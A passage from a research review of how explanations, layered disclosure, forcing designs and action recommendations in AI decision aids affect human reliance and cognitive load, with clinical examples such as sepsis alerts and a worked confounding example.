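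It is unclear whether they had really learned more. Anik and Bunt tested understanding by asking participants to name the systems' strengths and weaknesses and checking whether their points were accurate. The researchers call this a limited test because people can make plausible points without deep understanding and can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Participants also read the detailed explanations selectively and may have picked out whatever supported their first impression. The summaries sometimes left people uncertain. Anik and Bunt warn that detail may make people feel they understand more than they do and so rely too much on a system, but nobody in the study had to make a consequential decision.

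The results also apply more to global explanations than to the reasons for one alert. A hospital employee could read about a model's training data once, perhaps during staff training, and benefit from it for months. But a factor chart appears for every new patient, so even a little extra effort adds up over a shift.

### How to simplify without misleading

Todd Kulesza and colleagues distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). An explanation is sound if it describes the system accurately, and complete if it covers everything the system does. A chart with only the three longest of 20 bars can be sound, but it isn't complete. A chart that shows all 20 inputs as if the model added them up covers more, but it isn't sound if the effect of lactate depends on the patient's age. Soundness is close to what this report calls being faithful.

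In the study, 17 participants used a music recommender whose explanations varied in soundness and completeness. More complete explanations helped people understand how the recommender worked and made them feel that reading was worth the effort. People found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Oversimplified explanations can thus take more effort to read, because readers struggle to reconcile them with what the system does. The study was small, and a bad song recommendation does little harm, so its results justify testing short explanations carefully but don't prove that longer ones are better. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues report in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that Kulesza's group later recommended explanations that are sound and complete but not overwhelming.

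Designers can also shorten an explanation by combining details instead of deleting them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared the two approaches for explanations made of logical rules and found that removing irrelevant details reduced mental effort, while clustering them improved understanding. A sepsis alert could cluster details by showing one bar for all the blood pressure readings, as intensive care staff requested in Barda and colleagues' focus groups. In practice, it is hard to know which details are irrelevant, because a reading that makes no difference for most patients may reveal a mistake for the patient at hand.

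People don't necessarily want the shortest explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked eight people how much detail they preferred from an AI they used to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Six chose a medium amount, two chose the detailed option and nobody chose the brief one. The sample is tiny and the question measured only preference, but the result agrees with Anik and Bunt's finding that people may accept extra effort in return for detail.

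### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The strongest evidence that detail can harm decisions comes from four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw how it calculated the price, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

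In the first two experiments, participants saw an apartment, guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see how the two-input model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions followed theirs, although following it more would have made their estimates more accurate.

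The main test of error detection was an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers designed the test around the two-input model's large figure for bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than a similar one with a single bathroom. Participants who saw the calculation had the information needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who didn't see it.

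| Experiment | People | What was special about it | Did visible workings make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten to match the rest of the US | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No detectable difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

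Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. They support this with an analysis, not planned in advance, in which people who saw all the workings of the eight-input model did worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. But the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people caught the large error, and the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, whose two figures are not much to read. The workings may have done harm by drawing attention away from the apartment, or by making the prediction look like the result of a sensible calculation. In either case, a shorter explanation would not necessarily have prevented the harm.

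People who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and asked to take this into account, departed further from the inflated predictions. One relevant sentence did more to reveal the error than showing the whole calculation. Developers could add such warnings by training a second model to recognise unusual cases, but it would miss some, and people might then be less careful when no warning appeared. The experiment didn't test this possibility, because the warning appeared exactly where the prediction model had made a large mistake.

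Estimating prices before seeing the model may also have helped people notice the odd apartment. This is less certain because it depends on comparing the third experiment with the first two, which differed in other ways. For example, people in the third experiment saw their own first estimate when giving their final answer, whereas those in the first two saw their guess of the model's prediction.

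The paper also suggests hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but none of the four experiments tested this. Participants saw either a full display, with the workings visible throughout, or a short version that never showed them. Hiding the workings at first would achieve little if users clicked to see them and then overlooked the same error.

### Information behind a click

Putting information in a deeper layer makes it easier to miss. *Better Together?* (2024) gave novices explanations of an AI system at three levels of detail, with the hardest material in the third. Some participants said the information most critical to them was at that level, so difficulty was a poor guide to what people needed first. Several answered the study's questions by intuition instead of searching the explanations.

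The order of layers may also matter. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites work by Nourani and colleagues suggesting that people may understand a system better if they see a general explanation of it before the details of individual cases. This is a reason to introduce the model during training and limit alerts to information about the current patient.

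Showing details on request also gives users more control, which some studies have credited with improving understanding. The survey describes an experiment with 199 people in which participants learned more about an algorithm for predicting university admissions from an interactive display than from a static one. Kölmel and colleagues point out that people who can manipulate a display often see more information than people who can't, so the benefit may come from the extra information rather than from control.

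In one experiment, 64 people received counterfactual explanations of a simple classifier with equivalent information. One group used fixed settings, another had settings that the software varied at random, and the third adjusted the settings itself. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked. The groups did not differ detectably on tests of understanding, but mental demand and frustration were highest among people who controlled the settings. This suggests that giving users more choices isn't a benefit in itself. Progressive disclosure may not cause the same frustration, though, because pressing a button for more detail is far simpler than adjusting a counterfactual generator.

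### Tests that score decisions

Very few studies seem to have directly tested whether progressive disclosure makes decisions more accurate. Neither Springer and Whittaker nor Anik and Bunt had participants make decisions with a known correct answer. To test this directly, researchers could show one group the explanations all at once and another group the same explanations in layers, then count how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

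Some experiments come close to testing progressive disclosure. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students found more faulty steps when a solution appeared one step at a time than when it appeared as plain text. But the stepwise layout had other aids too, so showing the steps one at a time may not explain the gain. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people opened the dashboard's five explanations from a menu. No group saw all five at once, so the experiment can't show whether the menu was better or worse than a full display.

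*Better Together?* also summarises an experiment in which participants saw the AI's decision only when they asked for it, only after deciding for themselves, or only after a wait. These restrictions improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people disliked them. The benefit probably came from making people think before they saw the answer. Progressive disclosure usually shows the answer immediately and holds back the reasons, so these results are not evidence that it helps.

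### Which advice has a test behind it?

Much of the guidance on layering comes from interviews and professional experience. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, derived ten design principles from theory, contextual interviews with six home-care nursing staff, and interviews with six AI experts. Managing the flow of information is one of their themes. They illustrate the principles with mock-ups, which are not evidence that the designs would help anyone decide.

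Nielsen recommends stopping at two levels of disclosure because each further level makes information harder to find. He says that every level halves how easily it is found, but that this figure is an estimate and not a measurement. Springer and Whittaker's proposal has at least four levels, so a designer can't follow both recommendations, though each is reasonable.

| Advice | Where it comes from | Closest test |
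|---|---|---|
| Start with the output and add detail with each click | Springer and Whittaker, after interviews | Anik and Bunt found no reliable reduction in load, but people felt they learned more |
| Stop at two levels | Nielsen, from experience | No experiment described here compared different numbers of levels |
| Hide the model's workings until the user asks | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, after their experiments | They compared visible workings with none, but not with workings on request |
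| Group related details | Hospital staff, in interviews | Saribatur and colleagues found better understanding, using logical rules |
| Warn users about unusual cases | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as a remedy for missed errors | In their fourth experiment, people corrected large errors more |

Nielsen also advises designers never to hide information that is critical to a decision, yet he recommends showing an AI's answer first and its "error bars on request". These rules conflict in a decision aid, because users need to know how uncertain the output is to decide how far to trust it. It seems safer to show the uncertainty from the start. A sepsis alert could show the risk, the share of such alerts that turn out to be right, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. The full chart of factors could go behind a button, provided that the short list of factors on the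 first screen includes any input that looks wrong or out of date.

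## Do people read explanations, and what does reading them cost?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats but found that many participants had hardly looked at the explanations. They dropped their original questions and explored the data to find out what participants had done instead.

The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a table of grades, credits and family background, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw which details had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured cells in the table, a bar chart or text.

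### A few seconds per explanation

Half of the final decisions took less than six seconds. In the groups with the bar chart and the text, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The test was harsh because it used the easiest of the 15 students and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Some who did may have taken the instruction for a mistake.

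People took about twice as long over the final decision when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. They took 1.9 times as long with the coloured cells as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text.

The extra time did not make them better at judging the advice. When the AI disagreed with people who had no experience of AI, those who read the text switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% of the time if it was wrong. People with AI experience were better at telling good advice from bad, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. The text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, which Spillner and colleagues incorrectly describe as making people 6.5 times as likely to switch. For someone without AI experience, their model implies that the probability of switching rose from roughly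 a third to three-quarters.

People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and the higher figure is almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on students who were harder to judge.

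Reading an explanation can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed AI advice on shift plans. With explanations on the screen, they looked relatively more at the advice and less at the plan. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would save effort if the advice were right, but a planner who looks less at the shifts is less likely to notice a clash that the AI missed.

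### When checking is worth the effort

One account of this behaviour is that people skip explanations because reading them doesn't pay. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that a person with an AI's answer in front of them can accept it, solve the task alone or check the answer. Accepting costs almost nothing. People therefore check only if checking takes less effort than solving the task, and if what they stand to gain repays that effort. The account is in words, but a simplified version would be

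$$c_{\text{check}} < c_{\text{solve}} \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{check}} < p \cdot V$$

where $c$ is the cost in effort, $p$ the chance that the AI is wrong and $V$ how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 1 cent, a check that always catches the error is worth 0.2 cents. If a right answer earns 50 cents, the same check is worth 10 cents.

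This could explain why many experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Someone judging the calories in a photographed meal, for example, can estimate them directly or add up the calories of each ingredient an AI lists. Both take about the same effort, so the list gives them little reason to check the AI's answer.

### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also showed its route as a coloured path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

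| Study | What the researchers varied | How often people accepted a wrong exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coloured path or none, in small, medium and large mazes | Less often with the path, but only in large mazes |
| 2 | Coloured path or the same route in words ("left, up, right...") | More often with words, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the path made a mistake, in large mazes | Never, when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
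| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per maze, in large mazes | Less often with the larger bonus |

The coloured path made no difference in small mazes, because people could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the path. In large mazes, following the path took much less work than solving the maze. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the path as with it (95% credible interval about 2 to 16). A written description of the route contained the same information but was tedious to trace, and people who had it accepted wrong exits as often as people with no explanation.

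The zero in the third study comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw about three wrong suggestions, so up to about a fifth of people in general might still sometimes accept a wrong exit. The researchers recruited the groups with written routes and blue paths after the first study instead of assigning everyone at random from the start, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparisons.

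The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The offer changed after each choice until the person was indifferent between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for a coloured path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a coloured path than for a written route. Unlike the lending participants in Chan's experiments, they seem to have valued explanations roughly in line with their usefulness, perhaps because they had just practised with them.

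Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A nurse can read every bar of a factor chart correctly and still not know whether the patient has sepsis. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their explanations were perfect. Of the experiments described so far, the circuit-board inspection is probably the most similar to the mazes, because workers could compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board. For most medical predictions, making an explanation quicker to read would not make the prediction easier to check.

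### Effort, stress and time

Explanations may affect how demanding the work feels. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After a round without AI, the clinicians did four rounds of ten images with progressively more detailed AI output. After each round, they rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The table shows how far the ratings differed from the round in which clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis.

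| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and the suspected tumour's location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | −0.11 | +0.21 |

According to the paper's discussion, explanations generally lowered mental demand, but the most detailed version raised it. None of the differences in mental demand was statistically significant, though, and the most detailed version raised demand only relative to the version before it. It still scored slightly below the diagnosis alone. Only the increase in stress when the tumour's location first appeared was significant (p = 0.015). All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, so practice may have lowered the demand and tiredness may have raised the stress.

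Rezaeian and colleagues found a clearer effect on time. Clinicians took longer when the AI showed less than 90% confidence than when it showed no confidence figure (p = 0.009). The low figure may have made them more careful, but the images that got low figures were probably also harder for people.

Questionnaires can give different results from timers because they measure how demanding reading feels, not how long it takes. A doctor may spend a minute calmly reading a clear paragraph, or five seconds struggling with a chart before giving up. The paragraph would take longer but get a better rating. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, doctors were fastest with the table but found the decision tree less demanding.

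Page times also include more than reading. Truss and colleagues timed each page of their caption experiment. The median rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds when the chart had a caption, a difference that was indistinguishable from zero in their model. In an earlier sample of 63 people, pages with explanations took between 80% and 158% longer. The researchers had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of cognitive load, because it included time people spent entering their ratings or looking at another browser tab.

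A questionnaire at the end of a long task also cannot show when the work became difficult. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this from chat transcripts. They had 34 finance professionals carry out a complex valuation with help from GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. Software scored each message for intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented. A message scored high on extraneous load if, for example, it jumped between subtasks or fitted poorly with the conversation so far.

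People who used more of the AI's material produced better work, but work was worse where the estimated cognitive load was higher. The link with extraneous load was about three times as strong as the link with intrinsic load, and stronger still for less experienced professionals. The best predictor of a decline in quality was the AI changing the subtask unprompted. This does not prove that the load caused the decline, since a confused analyst may produce both a confused conversation and poor work. Lepine and colleagues studied general assistance, not explanations of predictions, but their result is a reason to be wary of chat-based aids that give reasons nobody asked for.

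### Ten seconds in an emergency

Whether longer reading time matters depends on what else the reader has to do. COMPOSER predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, so ten seconds of reading would make no difference to the flagged patient. But only about one alert in five is correct, so a nurse who spent ten seconds on each explanation would spend about 50 seconds for every real case, which is time away from other patients.

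A perfusionist whose patient's blood pressure is falling may not have ten seconds to read an explanation. The explanation has to be something they can take in along with the recommendation, such as the one measurement that triggered it. Staff could study the rest of the explanation when they review the case.

Average time is also a poor target for designers. A display that adds 10 seconds to every case takes up a lot of time, but one that adds 30 seconds only when the advice looks doubtful may be working as intended. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to report reading times separately for right and wrong advice, as Chu and colleagues did when comparing a more reliable AI with a less reliable one.

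### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip explanations because accepting the AI's answer is easy, designers can make accepting it harder. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine. Medical examples include checklists and a required pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. It failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

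Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI, according to an on-screen message, processed the image.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
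|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people still did much better on those meals without AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, so the gain that *Better Together?* describes was limited to the meals the AI got wrong. If a quarter of the meals had wrong advice, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People who had thought for themselves rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice.

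According to the paper, people did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. This conclusion rests on correlations between ratings and performance, with participants who gave higher ratings tending to do worse when the AI was wrong. The average ratings hardly differed between designs. On a five-point scale for wanting to use the system frequently, the ordinary designs scored 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62, a difference that was not significant. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also liked them significantly less, even though they benefited at least as much as others did. Part of the correlation may arise because people who trust an AI both rate it highly and copy its mistakes.

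The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which one to use. Such designs also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Those who worked with what-if scenarios missed errors most often, and those who worked with the plan's assumptions missed them least often (p = 0.008). The difference was small, but it suggests that the content of a prompt matters as well as the interruption.

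### Advice on request is not explanation on request

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people had to click a button to see both the AI's suggestion and its explanation. Before clicking, they had only the photograph and had to start thinking about the meal themselves. With progressive disclosure, users usually know the AI's answer before they decide whether to click for more, and accepting it takes less effort than reading on.

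A hospital that wanted nurses to think first would therefore have to hold back the risk score itself. That would defeat the purpose of an emergency alert, which is to draw a nurse's attention to a patient who might otherwise go unnoticed. Advice on request fits better where the user will examine the case anyway, as a radiologist does with a scan.

### Six additions to advice about meals

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of getting people to engage with an AI's advice on meal choices for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, with the AI's answer, and with the AI's answer plus one of the six additions. Two additions were explanations, one in text and one marked on the pictures. The others were confidence figures for the AI and the user, a request that users enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, reflective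 questions from the AI, and a chart of the user's and the AI's past performance.

People in the study who decided before seeing the AI's answer were about as easy to mislead as to correct. They abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. Deciding first therefore did not protect them from bad advice. Their overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, which was still below the AI's 77.5%.

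The comparison between the six additions is much less reliable, partly because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract says that text explanations improved accuracy, but the results section reports significant gains only for the visual explanations and the confidence figures. The paper also attributes a significant drop in trust to the AI's questions, but the table lists the same drop under the performance chart. Only the confidence figures are consistently reported to improve accuracy. Each addition was also tested with just 18 users. All six appeared after people had seen the AI's answer, which may have been too late to influence some of them. One participant given the confidence questions said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase."

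### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

When an explanation does change a decision someone has already made, it might correct a mistake or cause a new one. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, counted both outcomes among 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, and about half also saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind it. The researchers tampered with some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

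In the paper, a "positive consultation" is a change from a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice, and a "negative consultation" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after incorrect advice. Rejecting good advice is not a negative consultation. Both measures are counts, unlike Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, which divide by the number of opportunities. A person who starts with mostly right answers has far more chances to make a harmful change than a helpful one.

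On average, participants made 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones, so this AI left them slightly worse off. Going by the published correlations, people with the chart made about 0.1 more helpful changes and 0.3 more harmful ones than people without it. These small differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no sign that explanations discouraged helpful changes, and only a weak hint that they prompted harmful ones.

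Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from how transparent people felt the AI was. Those who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Once the statistical model accounted for these attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. The researchers interpret this as two opposing effects of explanations, which help people spot errors but also make them trust the AI more and feel less responsible.

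That hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment randomly assigned only the chart, not the attitudes. People filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had often deferred to it. Overall, felt transparency was associated with more helpful changes and, almost equally, with more harmful ones (0.174 and 0.173), as it would be if people who felt they understood the AI just followed it more often. A better test of the responsibility effect would be to tell one group that they must justify each decision to someone afterwards, then compare how many harmful changes people make with and without the chart.

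## Does a recommended action with its evidence work better than a risk score?

A nurse who reads the explanation for a sepsis alert and agrees with the alert still has to decide what to do for the patient. A risk score leaves that decision to the nurse, but some aids recommend an action, and a few also cite the trial or guideline behind it. Very few studies seem to have compared these outputs on the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from older reminder systems, small studies of clinicians' reactions, and research on how people treat citations.

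### One patient in four versions

Suppose the invented patient with a 35% predicted risk of sepsis also has heart failure. The table shows four ways an alert could present the case. The trial in the last row is also invented.

| Version | What the screen shows | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 35% risk of sepsis | Whether the patient looks as ill as the score suggests |
| Risk with factors | 35%, with lactate +12, age +6, blood pressure −3 | Whether the measurements are correct and up to date |
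| Action | "Give 2 litres of intravenous fluid over three hours" | Whether the action is feasible and fits the user's own plan |
| Action with evidence | The same action, a trial of 1,200 adults in which it lowered mortality, and a note that the trial excluded people with heart failure | Whether the trial supports the action and included patients like this one |

Only the last version includes a warning that the evidence may not apply to this patient, whose heart might not cope with 2 litres of fluid. But it omits the lactate level. If that reading came from a mislabelled blood sample, the doctor could notice the error from the factor chart but not from the trial. Evidence for an action can't replace the reasons for a prediction, because the prediction and the action can each be wrong.

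A risk score also doesn't determine the right action by itself. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer explained why in 1980 with what they called the threshold approach. Treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above

$$p^* = \frac{H}{B + H}$$

where $B$ is how much the treatment helps someone who has the disease and $H$ is how much it harms someone who doesn't. If the fluid has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 2 on the same scale, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%, and a patient with a 35% risk should get it. If heart failure raises the harm to 6, the threshold becomes 6/14, or 43%, and a patient with the same score should not. The figures for benefit and harm have to come from somewhere, usually trials, and a score of 35% contains neither.

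### What older decision support found

Hospitals used computerised decision support long before modern AI, mostly to apply simple rules such as reminding a doctor that a vaccination was due. In 2005, Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed 70 trials of such systems in the BMJ paper *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. About two-thirds of the systems had improved practice, and four of the 15 features the researchers coded independently predicted success. One was giving a recommendation rather than just an assessment (p = 0.019), for example suggesting an antidepressant instead of only noting that the patient is depressed. The others were providing the advice automatically as part of the clinician's workflow, providing it when and where the clinician makes the decision, and generating it by computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

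This is the closest the older literature comes to answering the question, but it compares different trials, and the systems that gave recommendations may have dealt with simpler problems, where the right action was obvious once someone remembered it. "Improved practice" also largely meant that clinicians did what the system advised more often. This measure is reasonable for a vaccination reminder, because the guideline behind it is sound. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, overreliance would also count as improvement.

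Kawamoto and colleagues also recorded whether systems justified their advice with research evidence. Providing this evidence was not among the four predictors, but 70 trials are too few to rule out a benefit.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), a larger analysis of 162 randomised trials, found different predictors of effectiveness. It counted a system as effective if it improved the trial's main outcomes or at least half of the secondary ones.

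| Feature | Odds of being effective, compared with systems without it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians had to give a reason for overriding the advice | 11.2 times | 2.0 to 63.7 |
| The system's developers ran the trial | 4.4 times | 1.7 to 11.4 |
| Patients received advice as well as clinicians | 2.8 times | 1.1 to 7.2 |
| Advice appeared in the electronic record or ordering system | 0.37 times | 0.17 to 0.80 |

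Giving recommendations instead of assessments is not on this list. The strongest predictor, having to give a reason, resembles the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, except that it adds effort only for people who reject the advice. Requiring a reason would probably make clinicians follow an AI's wrong recommendations more often, as well as its right ones. The confidence interval for this predictor is very wide, so the true effect could be a doubling of the odds or far larger. The second row is a reason for caution about the whole literature, since developers may run their systems better than others would, or judge them more favorably.

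Newer reviews mostly add estimates of how much these systems help. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a summary from the British pharmacy service SPS, describes a meta-analysis of 108 studies with 1.2 million participants. The meta-analysis found small to moderate improvements in care and small changes in patients' health. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 review, reports that the average gain in that meta-analysis was 5.8 percentage points, meaning that about six more patients in every hundred received the care that the system recommended.

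One reason for the small gains is that clinicians often don't use the systems, and wording an alert as an action doesn't help if nobody reads it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that average use was about 34%, and that only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies had reported use.

Researchers often haven't yet measured what clinicians do with AI output. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found little prospective evidence that AI had changed how doctors manage bowel, liver and pancreatic disease. The exception was colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. In the COLO-DETECT trial at 12 English hospitals, the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 48.4% to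 56.6% with AI. The software recommends no treatment, but the doctor can look at the marked spot and remove a polyp within minutes. An output may therefore be easy to act on because of when and where it appears, whatever its wording. However, more action did not mean finding more of the most serious disease in a Spanish screening programme, which found advanced growths in 34.8% of examinations with AI and 34.6% without it.

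### From changeable factors to advice

A decision aid can turn a prediction into advice by pointing out the risk factors that a person can change. Aditya Bhattacharya and colleagues tried this in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), with a dashboard designed to help health professionals suggest ways of lowering a patient's risk. They interviewed 11 healthcare experts about an early version, then compared several kinds of explanation with 45 healthcare experts and 51 patients. Participants preferred a display that compared the patient's measurements with those of other people in the data, which makes unusual values easy to see. The study compared how understandable, useful, actionable and trustworthy people found the explanations, but did not test whether participants would have given the right advice.

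One participant in Van Dort and colleagues' review saw no point in listing a history of hypertension. Naming factors that can be changed addresses that complaint, but it also makes users more likely to mistake a prediction for a claim about cause. If the screen shows that a lower body weight would have reduced the predicted risk of diabetes, most people will read that as advice to lose weight.

In this case the advice is good, because researchers have tested it. In 2002, the US Diabetes Prevention Program reported a trial with more than 3,000 people at high risk of diabetes, in which a programme of diet, exercise and weight loss reduced new cases by 58%. The dashboard's prediction could not have established this effect, because the model learned from records of what happened to different people rather than from an experiment.

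The best-known example of the danger is a model of pneumonia deaths that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A faithful counterfactual explanation of that model would be that the patient's risk would be lower if they had asthma. Nobody would act on that, but the same mistake is hard to spot when the input is a treatment.

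Imagine 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug mostly to the sicker ones.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (100) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill (100) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All (200) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

A model that knows who got the drug but not how ill they were will predict a 33% risk of death with it and 18% without it. The counterfactual is "without the drug, the predicted risk would have been 18%", which correctly describes the model. A doctor who stopped the drug as a result would be making a mistake, because fewer patients died with the drug in both groups. If severity is the only relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, the effect of giving the drug to everyone is

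$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug}, s)\,P(s) = 0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\%$$

where $s$ is severity and $do$ means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing who happened to get it. The same sum for giving the drug to nobody is 30%. The drug therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 points, while the counterfactual suggests that it raises the risk by 15.

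Adding severity to the model would solve the problem here, but hospital records don't capture everything a doctor sees. Even a model with the right causal structure would need information on whether a change is possible, how long it takes and what side effects it has. Until a counterfactual has that kind of support, it is safer to label it as a statement about how the software behaves and to take treatment advice from trials.

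### Doctors who negotiate with treatment advice

Another approach is to train a model to recommend treatments directly. The best-known example for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works in four steps:

1. The software divides each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour periods.
2. For each period, it places the patient in one of 750 groups with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements.
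3. It considers 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.
4. Using the records of past patients, it estimates which treatment gives patients in that group the best chance of survival, taking later periods into account.

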